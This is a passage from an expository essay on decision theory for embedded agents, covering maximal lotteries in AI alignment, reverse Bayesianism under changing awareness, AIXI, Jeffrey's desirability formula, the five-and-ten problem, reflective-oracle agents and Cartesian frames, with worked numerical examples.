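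Cycles are less troubling in groups. If a third of the voters rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The maximal lottery gives each option a probability of one third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes such lotteries for aligning AI with people who disagree. It cites a theorem that, under conditions like Fishburn's, only one way of combining people's preferences treats everyone equally, respects unanimity and ignores irrelevant alternatives, and this method selects maximal lotteries. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) extends the approach to sets of possible φ tables and chooses the lottery that does best in the worst case, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler's agents choose acts. Fishburn's theory has therefore found a use in AI, but as a theory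 of fair compromise rather than of a single rational agent.

### A fixed list of states and outcomes

Savage assumes one set S of states and one set X of outcomes, and requires the agent to rank every function from S to X. This framework cannot model discovery, because Bayes' rule can rule out states in S but cannot add a state that the agent never thought of.

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, mentions a planner who must choose a site for a nuclear power plant on an island and has not considered tsunamis. Suppose the planner starts with two states, quiet with a probability of 90% and earthquake with 10%. A plant on the coast has a utility of 1 if it is quiet and 0 if there is an earthquake. A plant inland costs more but has a utility of 0.8 in either state. The coast has the higher expected utility, 0.9.

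The planner then learns that tsunamis exist and that one could cause a meltdown on the coast. This adds a state and an outcome. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that the probabilities of the old states should keep their ratio, a rule they call reverse Bayesianism. If the planner gives a tsunami 4%, the other 96% splits nine to one, into 86.4% for quiet and 9.6% for an earthquake. The name fits because if the planner later rules out tsunamis, Bayes' rule returns the probabilities to 90% and 10%.

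Dietrich extends the idea to utilities, which may be stretched and shifted as long as the gaps between them keep their proportions. If the meltdown has a utility of −99 on the old scale, the planner can switch to a scale from 0 to 1, on which the old utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 become 1, 0.998 and 0.99. The planner could also have kept the old numbers here, but Dietrich shows that in general no choice of scales keeps utilities fixed through every change of awareness. His six axioms characterise agents that maximise expected utility at each level of awareness and revise their utilities and probabilities in this way. These agents must also have enough events, like coin tosses, whose probabilities never change. If awareness never changes, the axioms reduce to Savage's, so both consistency and recovery are straightforward.

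The theory does not determine how probable the new state is, and the decision may depend on that probability. With a 4% chance of a tsunami, the coast's expected utility falls to about −3.1. The coast remains the better site only if the chance is below about 0.1%. The planner could have reserved some probability for unknown events from the start, but would then have needed a utility for outcomes that nobody could describe.

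The planner may also have reason to change the old ratio. Many tsunamis come from undersea earthquakes, so a report that introduces the planner to tsunamis may also make earthquakes seem more likely. Defenders of reverse Bayesianism can reasonably answer that the report contains both a new concept and new evidence, and that Bayes' rule handles the evidence, but the two may be hard to separate in practice.

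A discovery can also undermine the old list instead of extending it. *Embedded Agency* describes ontological crises, in which an agent finds that its model or even its goal uses concepts that do not fit the real world. For example, an alchemist who values stores of phlogiston would have to decide what to value after learning that phlogiston does not exist. Dietrich's rules relate only the states and outcomes that survive a change, so they give no guidance if none survive.

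### The line between agent and world

Savage's agent has probabilities only for sets of states, so it has none for whether it will perform a certain act. It must also rank acts that nobody could perform, such as one that produces the outcome "I drink lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day.

AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner that Marcus Hutter published in 2000, also separates the agent from its environment. It considers every computer program that could turn its actions into observations and rewards, and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), so that simpler worlds count for more. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, AIXI does well in all computable environments, but it cannot itself be computed, so none of the programs it considers can contain it. *Embedded Agency* compares such an agent to someone playing a video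 game, who can hold the whole game in mind and never appears in it. A real agent is smaller than its world and made of the same parts, and the world may contain copies of it.

In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed part of this line by treating acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions. The desirability of a proposition p that can come true in the ways p₁, …, pₙ is

Des(p) = Des(p₁) · P(p₁ | p) + … + Des(pₙ) · P(pₙ | p)

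The probabilities depend on p, so an act can affect how likely the states are. Suppose a smoker gives a long life a desirability of 10 and a short one 0, and smoking adds 1 to either. The chance of a long life is 60% for those who smoke and 80% for those who quit. Smoking has a desirability of 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 1 = 7, and quitting has 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. If the smoker treated a long life and a short life as Savage states, smoking would be better in both. When acts make no difference to the probabilities of states, Jeffrey's formula agrees with Savage's.

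Instead of the sure-thing principle, Jeffrey assumes that if two propositions cannot both be true, "one or the other" ranks between them. He admitted that he included another axiom "because we need it". A drawback of his theory, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, is that preferences no longer determine a single probability function. The same notes report Isaac Levi's objection that probabilities for one's own acts make no sense, and replies by James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz. Elliott, in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, also argues that an agent can have degrees of belief about acts it is still considering. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommends Jeffrey's framework as a starting point for agents that are part of their world, not as a full solution.

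### Agents that reason about themselves

A remaining problem is how such an agent can consider an act it will not perform. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, a program can take $5 or $10. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. One such statement is "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

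1. Suppose P is provable. Then the program, if it searches long enough, finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the program gets $5.
3. The second half is also true, because the program does not take the $10, and in classical logic a conditional with a false first part is true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true, and this argument is itself a proof of that.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so the program takes the $5.

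Using a counterfactual conditional would block the argument at step 3, but there is no generally accepted account of such conditionals for mathematical facts about the agent's own program.

AIXI can be changed to predict its own actions with the same programs that it uses for everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that the modified agent may fail to learn even a world that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. Their proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and they do not know whether the agent's own choices could cause the failure. Rescaling the agent's predictions so that they add up to 1 solves the problem for deterministic worlds. Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles because the worlds it considers possible can include ones that contain the agent itself, though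 this version still assumes unlimited computing power.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) uses reflective oracles to build agents that jointly predict their own actions and those of others. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that assigns a 90% probability to its opponent making the same choice expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that treats its opponent's choice as independent of its own always defects.

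Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true world is among their agents' hypotheses, the agents' behaviour approaches an equilibrium in which each agent responds as well as possible to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. The grain of truth problem had been an obstacle to such results. They also show that an agent that favours simpler hypotheses about the world will expect other agents to be somewhat similar to it, because a world of similar agents has a shorter description. The dispute over whether an agent should cooperate for this reason is the same as in Newcomb's problem, because its choice does not cause the other agent's choice.

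### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames keep the boundary between agent and world but let the theorist move it. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild 2021) defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a set A of acts, a set E of environments, and a function that assigns a world a · e to each act a and environment e. An ordinary decision table is therefore a frame. In the paper's example, a driver can take a road by the sea or the highway, and the numbers in the table show how much she likes each result. She then discovers a country road.

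| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road (new) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first two rows form one frame and all three form another. A morphism from a frame (A, E) to a frame (B, F) consists of a map g from A to B and a map h from F back to E such that

a · h(f) = g(a) · f

for every a in A and f in F. Here g and h can match each act and each kind of weather with itself, so there is a morphism from the smaller frame to the larger one. There is none in the other direction, because no act in the smaller frame leads to a 6. Morphisms thus record what one agent can do that another cannot.

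Cartesian frames can describe a company as one agent, or its sales department as an agent whose environment includes the rest of the company. They can also treat a person who has made a commitment as part of the earlier, freer agent. So far, they have mainly added a language for such comparisons. Within each frame, the agent still chooses freely from outside its environment, so frames do not explain how an agent could fit a model of the world inside itself, or avoid taking the $5 in the five-and-ten problem.
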